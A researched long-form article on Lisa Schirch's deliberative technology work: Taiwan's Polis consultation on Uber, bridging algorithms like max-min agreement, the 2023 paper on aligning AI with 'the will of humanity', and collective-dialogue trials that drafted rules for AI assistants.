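# Lisa Schirch on deliberative technology, bridging algorithms and public input into AI

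## From peacebuilding to deliberative technology

Lisa Schirch is a professor at the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies. A peacebuilding scholar, she studies how the design of digital platforms worsens or eases conflict. She directs the institute's PeaceTech and Polarization Lab and runs a programme on social media, technology and peacebuilding for the Toda Peace Institute in Tokyo. Her central claim is that software can do some of a mediator's work for a large, divided public, by finding out what people agree on and presenting it to decision-makers. Since 2023 she has applied this idea to AI. She co-wrote a paper on aligning powerful AI systems with public will and, as part of an OpenAI programme, worked on a project that drafted rules for AI assistants from public input.

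Schirch brought some thirty years of peace work to deliberative technology, and knowing about that work makes the technology easier to understand. Other people developed nearly all of the software and mathematics.

### Mediation before software

Schirch grew up in the Mennonite church in Ohio. A University of Notre Dame feature on her career describes a formative experience working in a refugee camp for Nicaraguans while she was at Goshen College. She came away wanting to study how to involve people in peace processes, so that nobody simply imposes a settlement on them. A George Mason University profile, CRDC's *Lisa Schirch*, lists a first degree from the University of Waterloo, then a master's and a doctorate in conflict analysis and resolution from George Mason.

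Schirch began mediating for the Washington, DC courts in 1992 and taught peacebuilding at Eastern Mennonite University from 1995 to 2020. According to her official biography (Kroc Institute, *Lisa Schirch*), she also co-facilitated Fiji's national peace process in 2001 and led dialogues between Black and white city leaders in Richmond, Virginia, and between Afghan civil society leaders and the US military. Between 2009 and 2011 she did research in Afghanistan for a book on designing a peace process there. Formal talks include a handful of leaders, and the book sets out eight mechanisms for including local civil society as well.

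Schirch was still working on Afghanistan with Notre Dame faculty when she decided in 2021 to join the university, where her mentor John Paul Lederach was based. By then she also had a Toda project on technology and peace, which the Kroc Institute dates to 2016. Its first large publication was a 2021 edited book on the damage social media does in conflicts. Schirch told the university's feature writer that she then realized "we're just studying the negative side of technology" and began looking for tools that democracy activists could use.

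### What carries over from peace talks

Mediators separate a party's position, which is what it demands, from its interest, which is the need behind the demand. If a taxi driver's position is that Uber should be banned, the interest might be a living wage, or insurance rules that apply to everyone equally. Two opposed positions can't both be met, but the interests behind them may well be compatible. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) name peace negotiation as a model for their method because common ground of this kind makes the harder issues surmountable, even though final agreements usually contain trade-offs too.

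Inclusion matters in practice because people who had no part in a settlement have little reason to keep it, and some of them can wreck it. The facilitator has to be someone all sides accept as fair. Online, that job is split among whoever writes the question, whoever deletes statements, and whoever chose the formula that ranks the rest. Each of them can bias the result, and participants see much less of them than they would of a mediator across a table.

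Face-to-face methods are hard to scale. Konya, Turan and colleagues, including Schirch, point out in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) that ten people in a room can hear and answer everything said, but a few hundred cannot. They use *deliberative technology* to mean the tools and processes that let many people exchange views, weigh them and reach decisions together. The term is broad enough to cover a jury, but Schirch mostly means software, particularly what the paper calls a *collective response system*, in which participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Such systems can include around 10,000 people, compared with roughly 100 for a citizens' assembly, but they lose much of the empathy and open-endedness of talking face to face.

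### The Uber consultation in Taiwan

The collective response system Schirch writes about most is Polis, which is open-source and dates from 2012. Its co-founder Colin Megill told one of her workshops in 2024 that the idea came from watching the Arab Spring and Occupy Wall Street, where people could spread news through social media but had no way to deliberate there about methods or goals. Its best-known use is in Taiwan.

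Uber arrived in Taiwan in 2013. Audrey Tang, who led the later consultation and then became Taiwan's digital minister, recalls that the trouble started with UberX. Its drivers had no professional licences, paid no taxes and offered passengers no insurance, so they could undercut taxis. Taxi drivers surrounded the transport ministry in protest. In 2015 three ministries took the dispute to vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers from the civic-hacking network g0v ("gov zero") had built with the government. According to Shareable, the Polis stage ran for four weeks that summer.

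The instructions on the original page, vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, would look familiar to a mediator. The organisers asked participants to begin each statement with "I feel", put separate feelings in separate statements, and ask no questions. Participants did not need to reply to one another. The organisers wanted to see the spread of groups and the opinions that several sides shared, rather than a headcount.

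Participants then voted on other people's statements one at a time, choosing agree, disagree or pass. In *Sorting a Public?*, a critical study of the exercise, Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per participant. Only around 100 people wrote statements. The organisers had invited taxi and Uber drivers' groups and advertised on Facebook to reach a mix of regions and genders. This brought in the main parties, but the participants were not a random sample.

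What happened to the votes is set out by the software's makers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*. Moderators first removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, which left 98, half of what people had written. The software dropped anyone with fewer than seven votes, leaving 1,238 participants. It then worked through these steps:

1. It builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Where someone never saw a statement, the software fills the gap with the average vote on that statement.
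2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map by principal components analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which voters differ most, then the next. People who vote alike land near each other. Those who voted on few statements drift towards the middle, because most of their row consists of averages, so the software pushes them outwards by a factor of √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ the number that person voted on.
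3. It looks for clusters on the map with an algorithm called K-means, trying every number of groups from two to five. It keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups.
4. For each group and statement it estimates how likely a member is to agree, as (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes). The added 1 and 2 put a statement with no votes at one half. To find what is typical of a group, the software compares this figure with the one for everybody outside the group. To find common ground, it multiplies the figures for all the groups together.

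No step involves reading the text, so Polis worked in Chinese without any adaptation.

In the Uber consultation, the software found two groups, one for Uber and one against. That divide accounted for 22% of the variation in the votes. The next dimension, which seemed to track attitudes to regulation, accounted for only 6.2%, mainly because most people on both sides wanted some regulation. Both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance, and nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport generally.

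Agreement depended heavily on how statements were worded. The anti-Uber group rejected the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute that the taxi service could be better. The two sides disagreed about whether Uber was sufficiently regulated but agreed that regulation should be fair. Mediators call this the distinction between positions and interests, and here it emerged from tens of thousands of small votes without anyone having to draw it. A conventional poll that asked only the first question of each pair would have shown deadlock.

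### Scoring common ground

Polis's multiplication is one form of *bridging-based ranking*, the practice of ranking items by how well they are received across groups that usually disagree, and not by total votes or engagement. The researchers Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn developed the idea. Schirch's collaborators on the OpenAI project used a simpler version, *max-min agreement*, which equals a statement's level of agreement in the group that likes it least. If a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s, then

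a_min(s) = the minimum of a(s, G) over all groups G.

The statement with the highest minimum wins, hence the name. Take two statements and three groups of equal size:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Max-min agreement | Product, as in Polis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95% | 90% | 40% | 75% | 40% | 0.34 |
| Statement B | 72% | 70% | 71% | 71% | 70% | 0.36 |

A wins on the average, by 75 to 71, but B wins on max-min agreement, by 70 to 40. The product narrowly favours B, and A would come out ahead if its support in the third group rose from 40% to 42%. Under max-min, A can't win until support in its weakest group passes 70%. Choosing a formula therefore means deciding how much enthusiasm on one side may make up for reluctance on the other.

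Max-min agreement protects minorities, but it also gives each of them something close to a veto. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores group size and depends entirely on the group that agrees least. The result therefore depends heavily on how groups are defined. Polis derives its groups from the votes, while the OpenAI project used demographic categories such as age, religion and party. Vague statements also score well, a weakness I expect any bridging score to share. For example, both camps in Taiwan put safety first but still disagreed about whose drivers were safer.

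The other technical problem is missing votes, since most people in a large exercise never see most statements. Polis fills the gaps with averages when it draws its map, which treats an absent voter as a typical one, but its agreement scores use only the votes people cast. Remesh, a commercial platform whose founder Andrew Konya is Schirch's main technical collaborator, includes predicted votes in its totals. It uses a model to predict how each participant would have voted on the statements they never saw, based on the votes that were cast, a method called *elicitation inference*. For example, someone who has sided with the taxi drivers on ten statements will get a different prediction on the eleventh from someone who has sided with Uber.

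### From shared statements to rules

Tang took the points of consensus from Polis into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and Taiwan's transport ministry afterwards revised several clauses of the ride-sharing regulations. Tang describes the outcome as a bargain in which Uber became a registered taxi fleet that does not undercut the meter, while ordinary taxis no longer had to be yellow and could charge more when demand was high. The same law let rural co-operatives, such as those of people who care for the elderly, dispatch rides through an app and earn extra income.

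The shared statements that Small and colleagues report are principles about insurance, safety, fair regulation and better taxis, not details such as the colour of a cab. Presumably the negotiators and the ministry supplied such details, and the consultation showed them where they might reach a deal. Inclusion was also difficult. In another talk, Tang said that vTaiwan's existing process "doesn't work" for Uber, because its legitimacy had rested on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing on the working group.

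Schirch gives a simpler account in *Discourse Correction*, an essay for Notre Dame's magazine. She writes that Polis users came to agree that Uber should have no competitive advantage over taxis and that its cars should be registered, and that the government based its regulations on those deliberations. She sees the case as being about civic agency, people's belief that they can shape the policies that affect them. She attributes it to design: participants help frame the question, many platforms let them stay anonymous, and without a reply button they have nowhere to post personal attacks.

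In the March 2024 policy brief *Defending Democracy with Deliberative Technology*, Schirch (2024) recommends the tools in general terms to policymakers, think tanks, technology companies and civil society as a way to increase civic engagement, build trust in institutions by bringing government closer to public will, digest large amounts of written input, produce new policy options and depolarize debate. A summary by the Keough School of Global Affairs, her school at Notre Dame, adds that they can reduce "toxic polarization toward people in opposing groups".

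Taiwan is good evidence for only some of these claims. The Uber consultation processed a large amount of input and turned up options that the two camps had not been discussing. But the data are votes on statements, so they can show that a taxi driver and an Uber passenger both want insurance, but not that either of them came to trust the government more or dislike the other side less.

Moats and Tseng raise a more awkward objection. Schirch's essay argues that the cure for toxic polarization is a map that "reveals more poles", since policy choices are rarely binary, but the most famous Polis map has only two. When Moats and Tseng reexamined the data, they saw one broad spectrum of voters that the algorithm had split into a pro and an anti camp, and comments whose content and sequence suggested more nuanced positions. The software also tries two to five groups and never one, so it cannot show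 that a public has no camps. The objection does not undermine the finding about insurance, since people on every part of the spectrum supported it, but it does count against treating the groups as a discovery about Taiwanese society.

Schirch was writing more cautiously by June 2024, when her workshop brought 47 participants from 19 countries to Notre Dame. Tang spoke by video link, and staff of the peacebuilding organisation Build Up described using Polis in Guinea-Bissau, Burkina Faso and Sudan. In her report on the workshop, *Deliberative Technology*, Schirch (2024) observes that the tools need a lot of human guidance and that most of the cost is staff time. Her open questions include how to choose the guiding question, how to prepare balanced background material when people no longer share a set of facts, and when it would be better to meet in person. Small and colleagues on the Polis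 team share these concerns about facilitation and admit that their platform relies on "benevolent moderators".

### vTaiwan after Uber

Konya and colleagues report that vTaiwan used Polis on dozens of issues, with more than 200,000 participants in total. The government's record of listening to them is weaker than the Uber story suggests.

vTaiwan never had binding force. The 2015 page promised only that the organisers would ask the transport ministry to respond. Three years later, MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) called the process promising and reported that politics was keeping it from getting greater traction. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who otherwise thinks well of the platform, has said that nobody has used it for a major decision since 2018, a criticism that an interviewer put to Tang in a transcript published by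 PDIS, Tang's office in government. And the state has since stepped back. In its case study of the project, People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, the participation network describes volunteers who still open each deliberation with a round of Polis and now use AI tools to save time on analysis. They do so, People Powered notes, without direct government support.

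Tang answered in a 2020 interview on archive.tw that vTaiwan "keeps generating useful experiments". Tang's examples, all for that year's election, were crowdsourced fact-checking, a voting guide and a scheme that paired supporters of the rival political camps to meet in person. This is a reasonable defence of vTaiwan as a place to experiment, but in making it Tang more or less concedes Hsu's point about decisions.

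A second defence, which is fair to vTaiwan but hardly encouraging for the field, is that other places have done no better. In The Living Library's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, a former admirer of the project finds the outcome disappointing but far from unique, noting that Madrid's platform drew almost half a million sign-ups and 28,000 proposals, only one of which became policy.

The third is that the work moved elsewhere. Small and colleagues report that Polis became part of Join, the Taiwanese government's participation platform, to which half the country's citizens subscribe. Join has the official standing that vTaiwan lacked. Authorities give petitioners thorough replies, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation*, and by June 2022 people had submitted 13,853 proposals, of which 289 reached the threshold of 5,000 supporters. But the foundation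 lists a lack of deliberation as Join's first limitation. Taiwan ended up with one platform where people deliberate and another that the government must pay attention to. The research agenda in Schirch's workshop report covers this problem, including when policymakers will respond to a public consensus and how to measure whether they have.

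## The 2023 paper "Deliberative Technology for Alignment"

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, which Konya and colleagues posted on 6 December 2023, is a plan for tying powerful decision-makers, including future AI systems, much more closely to public agreement. In Taiwan, by contrast, ministries could ignore whatever the public agreed on in Polis. The title page lists Andrew Konya and Lina Qui of Remesh, Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute, Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, Daanish Masood, Flynn Devine of the Collective Intelligence Project, Schirch, and Isabella Roberts of Northeastern University London. It also credits a "Deliberative Alignment Forum", a series of discussions held about every two weeks for seven months from March 2023. Colin Megill of Polis and Teddy Lee of OpenAI took part, though this did not mean they endorsed the paper.

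The paper does not list individual contributions, so Schirch shares responsibility for its claims with seven other people. Schirch's own policy brief of March 2024 covers the institutional half of the programme.

### The will of humanity

"Deliberative Technology for Alignment" starts from the value judgement that humanity should keep, and extend, its ability to choose its own future. Konya and colleagues do not defend this judgement, and they tell readers who would rather hand the future to a superior artificial intelligence that the paper is probably not for them. They argue that governments, companies and perhaps soon AI systems have enough resources to shape the future, and that each pushes towards some range of outcomes. If they all pushed towards the same range, whoever chose it would in effect have chosen humanity's future. They conclude that humanity should make that choice, and that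 the target for every powerful system should be the *will of humanity*.

The definition comes from Thomas Hobbes, who called the will the last appetite or aversion before an act. Konya and colleagues extend it to everyone's considered preferences about possible futures, of the kind that lead to voluntary action. They exclude preferences that show up only in mindless scrolling and include all others, even those that contradict one another.

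To make this usable by a computer, they propose a *will matrix*, a table with a row for each person and a column for each "item", meaning any content that describes a feature of the future. An item might be a sentence about global temperature, a line of scripture or a virtual-reality tour of a planned city. The cell w_ij records how well item j matches the will of person i. The matrix extends the Polis table of people and statements to everyone alive and to anything they might want.

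Some wishes in the table depend on beliefs. In the paper's example, a person wants there to be no nuclear reactors because they think reactors cause cancer. They would drop that wish if they stopped believing this, but they also want people not to die slow and painful deaths, and they want that for its own sake. Konya and colleagues compare these two wishes to what mediators call a position and an interest. They also concede that a plain table can't record which wishes depend on which beliefs, so a fuller version might need a network of causes.

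### What counts as evidence of will

Konya and colleagues count an act as an expression of will only if it is deliberate and voluntary and both sides understand its effect on the future. An ordinary survey answer does not qualify, because nothing happens as a result of it. But if an item had three buttons, one making it more likely to come true, one making it less likely and one doing nothing, people who knew this would reveal their will by clicking. When the United Nations used Remesh during the Libyan peace process, participants learned who would receive the results and what those people could do with them. The organisers paid nobody because they did not want money to pressure people into joining.

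This is a demanding test. The paper counts vTaiwan's Uber consultation as a pass because the invitations explained how the results would inform policy. But the organisers had promised only to ask the ministry for a response, and a vote on vTaiwan after the government stepped back would hardly qualify. An appendix proves that clicks have their advertised effect in a simple case, provided that at least one system is already acting on the matrix. A new global matrix would therefore be hard to start, because its votes would not be evidence of will until a powerful system used them, and powerful systems would have little reason to use votes that were not yet evidence of will.

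The table's size is another problem. If each of 8 billion people contributed one item, every person would have 8 billion judgements to make. At ten seconds each, someone who worked nonstop for a year would make about 3.2 million, or 0.04% of their row, and would need more than 30 lifetimes to finish.

Smaller exercises have the same problem, because the number of cells grows with the square of the number of participants, while the number of votes grows only linearly. If everyone writes one statement and casts 50 votes, 1,000 people fill 5% of their table and 100,000 people fill 0.05%. Konya and colleagues hope to fill the rest by predicting the missing votes (elicitation inference), and cite early work suggesting that a fixed number of votes per person might be enough.

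Recent work makes this look riskier. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) tested prediction models on four consultations with about 90,000 participants, a million votes and 22 languages. Models that were about equally accurate on individual votes differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of agreement. In an illustration, a model predicts 75% of the missing votes correctly but puts a popular proposal's approval at 40% instead of 80%. Konya and colleagues suggest, among other checks, holding back some real votes and seeing how many the model predicts correctly, but Lequeu and colleagues find this measure insufficient. Max-min agreement would be especially vulnerable to prediction errors, because a mistake about one group is enough to change the score.

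### From will to action

An *alignment system*, in the paper's terms, is anything that tries to steer the future towards the will of humanity or of some part of it. It has five parts, which Konya and colleagues find in parliaments as well as in software:

| Part | In a democracy | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sense will | Elections and polls | Votes on a collective response system |
| Identify actions | Legislators draft options | The model drafts several answers |
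| Predict effects | Experts study each option | A model predicts what each answer would lead to |
| Assess the match | Legislators compare the forecasts with what voters want | A model scores the predicted effects against each item |
| Execute | The executive carries out the choice | The system gives the best-scoring answer |

The ideal system picks the action a that maximises

Σ P(x | a) · φ(x, w),

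where x is a possible future state of the world, P(x | a) is its probability if the system takes action a, φ(x, w) is how well that state matches the will matrix w, and the sum runs over all states at all later times. No real system could compute this, so the paper offers an approximation for language models:

1. The model drafts candidate answers to a user's request.
2. A second prompt asks a language model what effects on the future each answer would have.
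3. A third prompt asks how well those effects fit each item in the matrix, from −1 (they contradict it) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (they fulfil it). Call this e_j for item j.
4. A formula combines everyone's ratings of item j into one number, W_j.
5. The system multiplies W_j by e_j, adds up the results for all the items, and chooses the answer with the highest total.

Developers could run this each time the model answers, or use the totals as a reward in training. Small trials with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced scores for a few answers and items. They showed that 2023 models could carry out the steps, but did not show that the scores were right.

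The main difference from ordinary training on human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and a reward model learns to imitate those ratings, is that Konya and colleagues would rather have people rate effects. They have two reasons. People can misjudge what an output will lead to. Ratings of outputs are also a guide only to similar outputs, whereas a rating of an effect applies to any action that would bring it about, including kinds of action no rater has seen. This wider reach matters more as AI systems do more things. But the approach depends on the system forecasting effects correctly. Knowing that the public wants cheaper housing gives little guidance to a system that is wrong about what makes housing cheaper. Step 3 is also expensive, because it needs a separate call to the model for every item in a table that is supposed to keep growing.

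The paper calls systems that use deliberative technology in this way "deliberative alignment", a term that has since caused some confusion. An OpenAI event page in April 2024 described Konya as working on "deliberative alignment for AI and institutions". OpenAI researchers later gave the same name to an unrelated training method that does not involve the public. It teaches a model to identify the relevant safety policies and reason about them before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how a reasoning model receives a request with the policies that apply to it, then writes out its reasoning and a reply, which are used as training material.

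### The choice of formula

Step 4 is the one that the paper leaves open. Suppose that three people have rated two items, that output X would fulfil only item 1, and that output Y would fulfil only item 2:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 (output X) | 1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Item 2 (output Y) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

X has the higher average, 0.4 to 0.3. Y wins if the options are compared by their lowest score, as max-min agreement does with groups, by 0.3 to −0.8. Person 3 can't stop X under averaging even by rating it −1, the bottom of the scale, because its average would still be 0.33. When only the lowest score counts, X stays at −0.8 however highly the other two people rate it.

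Konya and colleagues use averages in an appendix to keep the algebra simple, but take no position on the right formula. They point out that the impossibility results about voting assume fixed preferences, while deliberation lets people change their minds. This helps only if people end up agreeing. If they don't, the lack of a formula damages the paper's central argument that any target other than the will of humanity risks overriding people's choices. Both X and Y can fairly be called what these three people want, and whoever picks the formula decides between them.

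Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, make this point against the whole family of methods and quote the 2023 paper's definition of the will matrix. In one example, four voters rank three options a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a. Option a wins on first choices, with four out of seven. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, b wins by 9 to 8. They conclude that a collective will doesn't exist apart from the procedure that produces it. This is compatible with the 2023 paper's literal definition of the will of humanity as a collection of individual wills, but a system can't act on that collection without a procedure for combining them.

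Step 5 involves a second, less obvious choice, because adding up across items rewards repetition. A hundred rewordings of one wish would carry a hundred times its weight. Revel and Pénigaud note that the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements from people's written opinions, uses a voting rule designed to resist such clones. The 2023 paper only notes that research on voting rules does not directly cover this kind of adding up. The wider problem was still unsolved in 2026, when *AI Finds A Way* described reliable ways of eliciting, combining and acting on changing preferences as an active area of research.

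### Three mandates

Konya and colleagues end with three "mandates for action".

The first is to measure the will of humanity in a way that nearly everyone accepts as legitimate, and give the results away. They imagine people voting continuously on a system like Polis or Remesh, small teams in each country reaching those without internet access, and an international organisation supported by an endowment so that no funder can pressure it.

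The second is to build deliberative technology into governments, companies and bodies like the UN. "Deliberative Technology for Alignment" advises showing politicians that the technology helps them get re-elected and companies that it helps them sell.

The third is to make sure that the most powerful AI systems follow the will of humanity. One proposal is a tax equal to a system's revenue multiplied by its misalignment score, which would range from 0 to 1 and depend on the formula in step 4. A company earning $10 billion from a system that scored 0.2 would owe $2 billion. Other proposals are to license advanced AI, hold a worldwide deliberation on how to govern it, and build the winning system oneself.

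The suggested budget is $10 billion to $100 billion a year. It rests on a guess that about a quarter of the power humanity uses already serves its will, and on a rule of thumb that firms spend $1 on market research for every $50 they spend carrying out a decision. These figures are best read as a rough indication that the budget should be large.

A more speculative idea runs through the third mandate, that alignment could improve automatically as AI does. In the weak version, better models make better tools, as when Remesh began using GPT-4 to summarise results. In the strong version, the model being supervised also predicts the effects of its own answers, extends the will matrix and does the scoring, so any gain in its general ability also improves the supervision. Konya and colleagues call this conjecture and say it needs experiments. The obvious danger is that the model evaluates its own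 answers, so if it overlooks a harm when writing an answer, it will probably overlook the same harm when predicting the answer's effects. Greater capability doesn't make a model even-handed either. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research in which summaries by language models systematically underrepresented minority views.

### Objections

The first criticism of the paper came from a co-author, Ovadya, in an appendix titled "Concurrence with caveats". He agrees that AI's growing power must be subject to collective decisions, and that a public record of what people deeply want would be a valuable input. But he has "significant misgivings" about the paper's language. The phrase "the will of humanity" could suggest that humanity is a monolith with coherent goals. A "signal" could seem sufficient even if it came mostly from something like a poll, without the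 context that deliberation provides. He also thinks talk of winning the AI race may be counterproductive.

The main text answers the first of these fairly well, since it stresses throughout that wills conflict. Its answer to the second is weaker. Participants are supposed to have enough time to think, but the plan for a global signal consists largely of quick votes on other people's statements, and filling more of the table requires quicker votes. The paper has no real reply on the race, and states that the only way to guarantee a good outcome is to win.

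Later work on delegating deliberation to AI bears on Ovadya's second worry. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways for 746 people to help divide an AI safety budget: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent that had interviewed them, and giving an interview to a single model that then decided alone. Most people preferred to speak for themselves, and they changed their views more when they did. Sending an agent still closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness, which is encouraging where people have little time to deliberate. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, however, agents had more influence when instructed to write at length or cooperate less. The team had first asked agents to write policy statements, but dropped this because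 the simulated participants were satisfied almost immediately. They began to disagree when they had a fixed sum to divide. A will matrix full of agreeable sentences might well hide conflicts in the same way.

Konya and colleagues raise three more problems. The first is that the more influence a will signal has, the stronger the incentive to manipulate what people want. They suggest ways to catch bots and colluding voters, but list persuasion that works on real people as an open problem. The second is verification. They propose publishing the votes and the prediction model, and recording participants' rough locations so that outsiders can check the geographical spread. They also warn against leaving the checking to governments or for-profit companies. This is good advice, and it applies to Konya's own company, Remesh, which the paper names as a possible source of the signal. The third is that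 the paper treats AI systems as lifeless tools. If people come to see some of these systems as conscious, with a will of their own, forcing them to serve humanity's will would raise ethical questions, which Konya and colleagues pose but do not try to answer.

Another worry is that the public may be wrong. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that a fair process can still produce bad norms. Konya and colleagues could answer that otherwise somebody else would decide. That answer is somewhat persuasive if the decision would otherwise fall to a company's in-house ethicists, but much less so to a minority that has been outvoted.

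Revel and Pénigaud think that a public can learn about itself from tools like Polis and Remesh, but that these tools should never produce binding decisions. Citizens can see how votes are counted and can vote out a government that misreads them, but they can't see how a model infers what they want or remove it when it is wrong. The first two mandates could be compatible with this restriction if officials consulted the will matrix and answered for what they did about it. The restriction would rule out an AI system that chooses its actions by maximising a score against the matrix.

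## Three trials of collective dialogues

Schirch and her collaborators tried out the more practical parts of this programme three times in 2023 and 2024. They drafted rules for AI assistants, built an automated score for answers about mental health, and looked for joint demands among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Each trial used *collective dialogues*, moderated online sessions in which participants read background material, answer open-ended questions and vote on one another's answers.

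All three trials ran on Remesh, and Konya, who founded the company, is the lead author of all three papers. The bylines state the affiliation, but none of the papers lists it as a limitation. The affiliation matters less for the final support figures because, at least in the first and third trials, they come from people voting directly on a finished text, not from Remesh's predictions of missing votes.

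### Rules for AI assistants

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October and release its code as open source. The results would not bind OpenAI, "at least for now", and the company cared more about improving the process than about the answers. Nearly 1,000 teams applied.

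Schirch's own role is clearest in this trial. She designed and tested the process with Konya and Colin Irwin of the University of Liverpool. Konya built the AI tools, and Ovadya advised. The process has five steps:

1. **Public views.** Between 250 and 300 Americans join a dialogue about, say, medical advice from AI. They learn about the issue, see what others think and then give their views. In a live session the moderator can add questions along the way.
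2. **First draft.** Software picks out the answers with the highest max-min agreement across demographic groups. GPT-4 turns them into policy clauses, finds the answer closest to each clause and estimates how well it justifies the clause. The facilitators then choose which clauses to keep.
3. **Expert revision.** Specialists point out errors, gaps and awkward cases, and the facilitators revise the text.
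4. **Public revision.** A second group of 250 to 300 people comments on the draft. The facilitators try to meet the concerns of those who oppose it, and compile a "citizens' statement" of the most widely accepted reasons for and against.
5. **Final vote.** A sample of 1,000 people reads the policy and the citizens' statement, then votes on each clause and on the whole.

Konya and colleagues ran the process three times, and each run took about two weeks. Bridging support is the lowest level of support for a policy among groups defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and party.

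| Topic | Participants | Cost of recruiting them | Overall support | Bridging support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% |

The costs cover only participants. According to Schirch's later workshop report, most of the cost of such exercises is staff time, so a government or company copying this one would probably pay considerably more than $10,000.

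The team chose vaccines as a stress test because Americans are so divided about them. The resulting policy, which began as several hundred people's typed answers, includes the clause "In cases of contradiction between pharmaceutical company information and medical journals, prioritize medical journals." All three policies won at least 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

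Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%. In the medical guidelines, 81% of voters wanted the assistant to make clear that it is not a doctor, but only 63% backed the clause telling it to offer research instead of a diagnosis or treatment advice. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that every session included a small group, outvoted by the majority, who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason.

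#### What the facilitators decided

The facilitators had a lot of discretion. They wrote the background material and the questions, found experts through their own contacts, selected the clauses, made the edits and chose the arguments that the final 1,000 voters would read. Konya and colleagues accept that biased or ignorant facilitators could make the process less legitimate, and suggest detailed guides, careful automation and more transparency. The final vote is some check on the facilitators, but voters could only support or reject what they were shown, so other facilitators might have produced a quite different policy with equally high support.

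Participants also had little time to learn about the subject, and everyone received the same material regardless of what they already knew. Konya and colleagues conclude that the process suits only issues that the public can learn about quickly. They suggest running it longer, with experts answering questions, or having chatbots tailor the material to each person, if the chatbots can be kept from making things up.

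The team asked some questions twice to see whether people were deliberating at all. After the first two dialogues, more participants thought the public had useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. In the third, support for each policy rose after people had gone through it clause by clause. Konya and colleagues call this "basic evidence" that views changed. But there was no comparison group, and people who have just spent an hour giving their insights may be inclined to say such insights are useful.

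In a further check, GPT-4 compared every clause with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found no conflicts. This check was easy to pass, since GPT-4 classified between 73% and 87% of the pairs as unrelated.

#### Disagreements that bridging leaves out

Because the draft starts from the answers with the highest max-min agreement, a view that one group holds strongly and another rejects is unlikely to appear in it. Konya and colleagues concede that the process does not handle questions that must be decided even though no consensus exists. They suggest that organisers could then rank answers differently, such as by a simple count of approvals.

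Later evidence suggests a simple count would make the problem worse. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared methods of choosing a short list of statements, using Remesh dialogues in which Americans discussed protest. One measure was the share of people who approved of nothing on the list. On the two most divisive questions, choosing the statements with the most approvals did no better than choosing at random. Bridging by max-min agreement consistently did better, but it usually trailed methods designed for proportional representation.

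Proportional methods guarantee some representation to any large enough group that agrees on a statement. Suppose a list of five statements has to represent 300 people. Whenever 60 of them approve of the same statement, at least one of those 60 must approve of something on the list. Max-min agreement doesn't guarantee this, because any one group can in effect veto a statement. Some votes in the Remesh data were predictions, but Hafid and colleagues found the same pattern in data from a British online citizens' assembly where every vote was real.

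Bridging may still be the right choice for writing rules. A proportional list gives officials a fairer picture of a divided public, but its items may contradict each other, and an AI assistant can't follow two opposing rules about vaccines. It would make sense to draft the policy with bridging and publish a proportional list next to it, so that whoever adopts the policy can see which views the draft leaves out.

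### What OpenAI did with public input

In its January 2024 account, OpenAI praised the vaccine result and announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models and pilot the grant teams' prototypes. The account included no commitment to adopt the three sets of guidelines.

OpenAI later used a method closer to a survey. In February 2025 it mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and in August it published results in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to a series of prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. The rankings differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

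Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't ask the participants about the final proposals, so the exercise had no equivalent of the final vote in the 2023 trial. It also involved little deliberation, because participants could write their own criteria for a good answer but nobody else in the study saw them.

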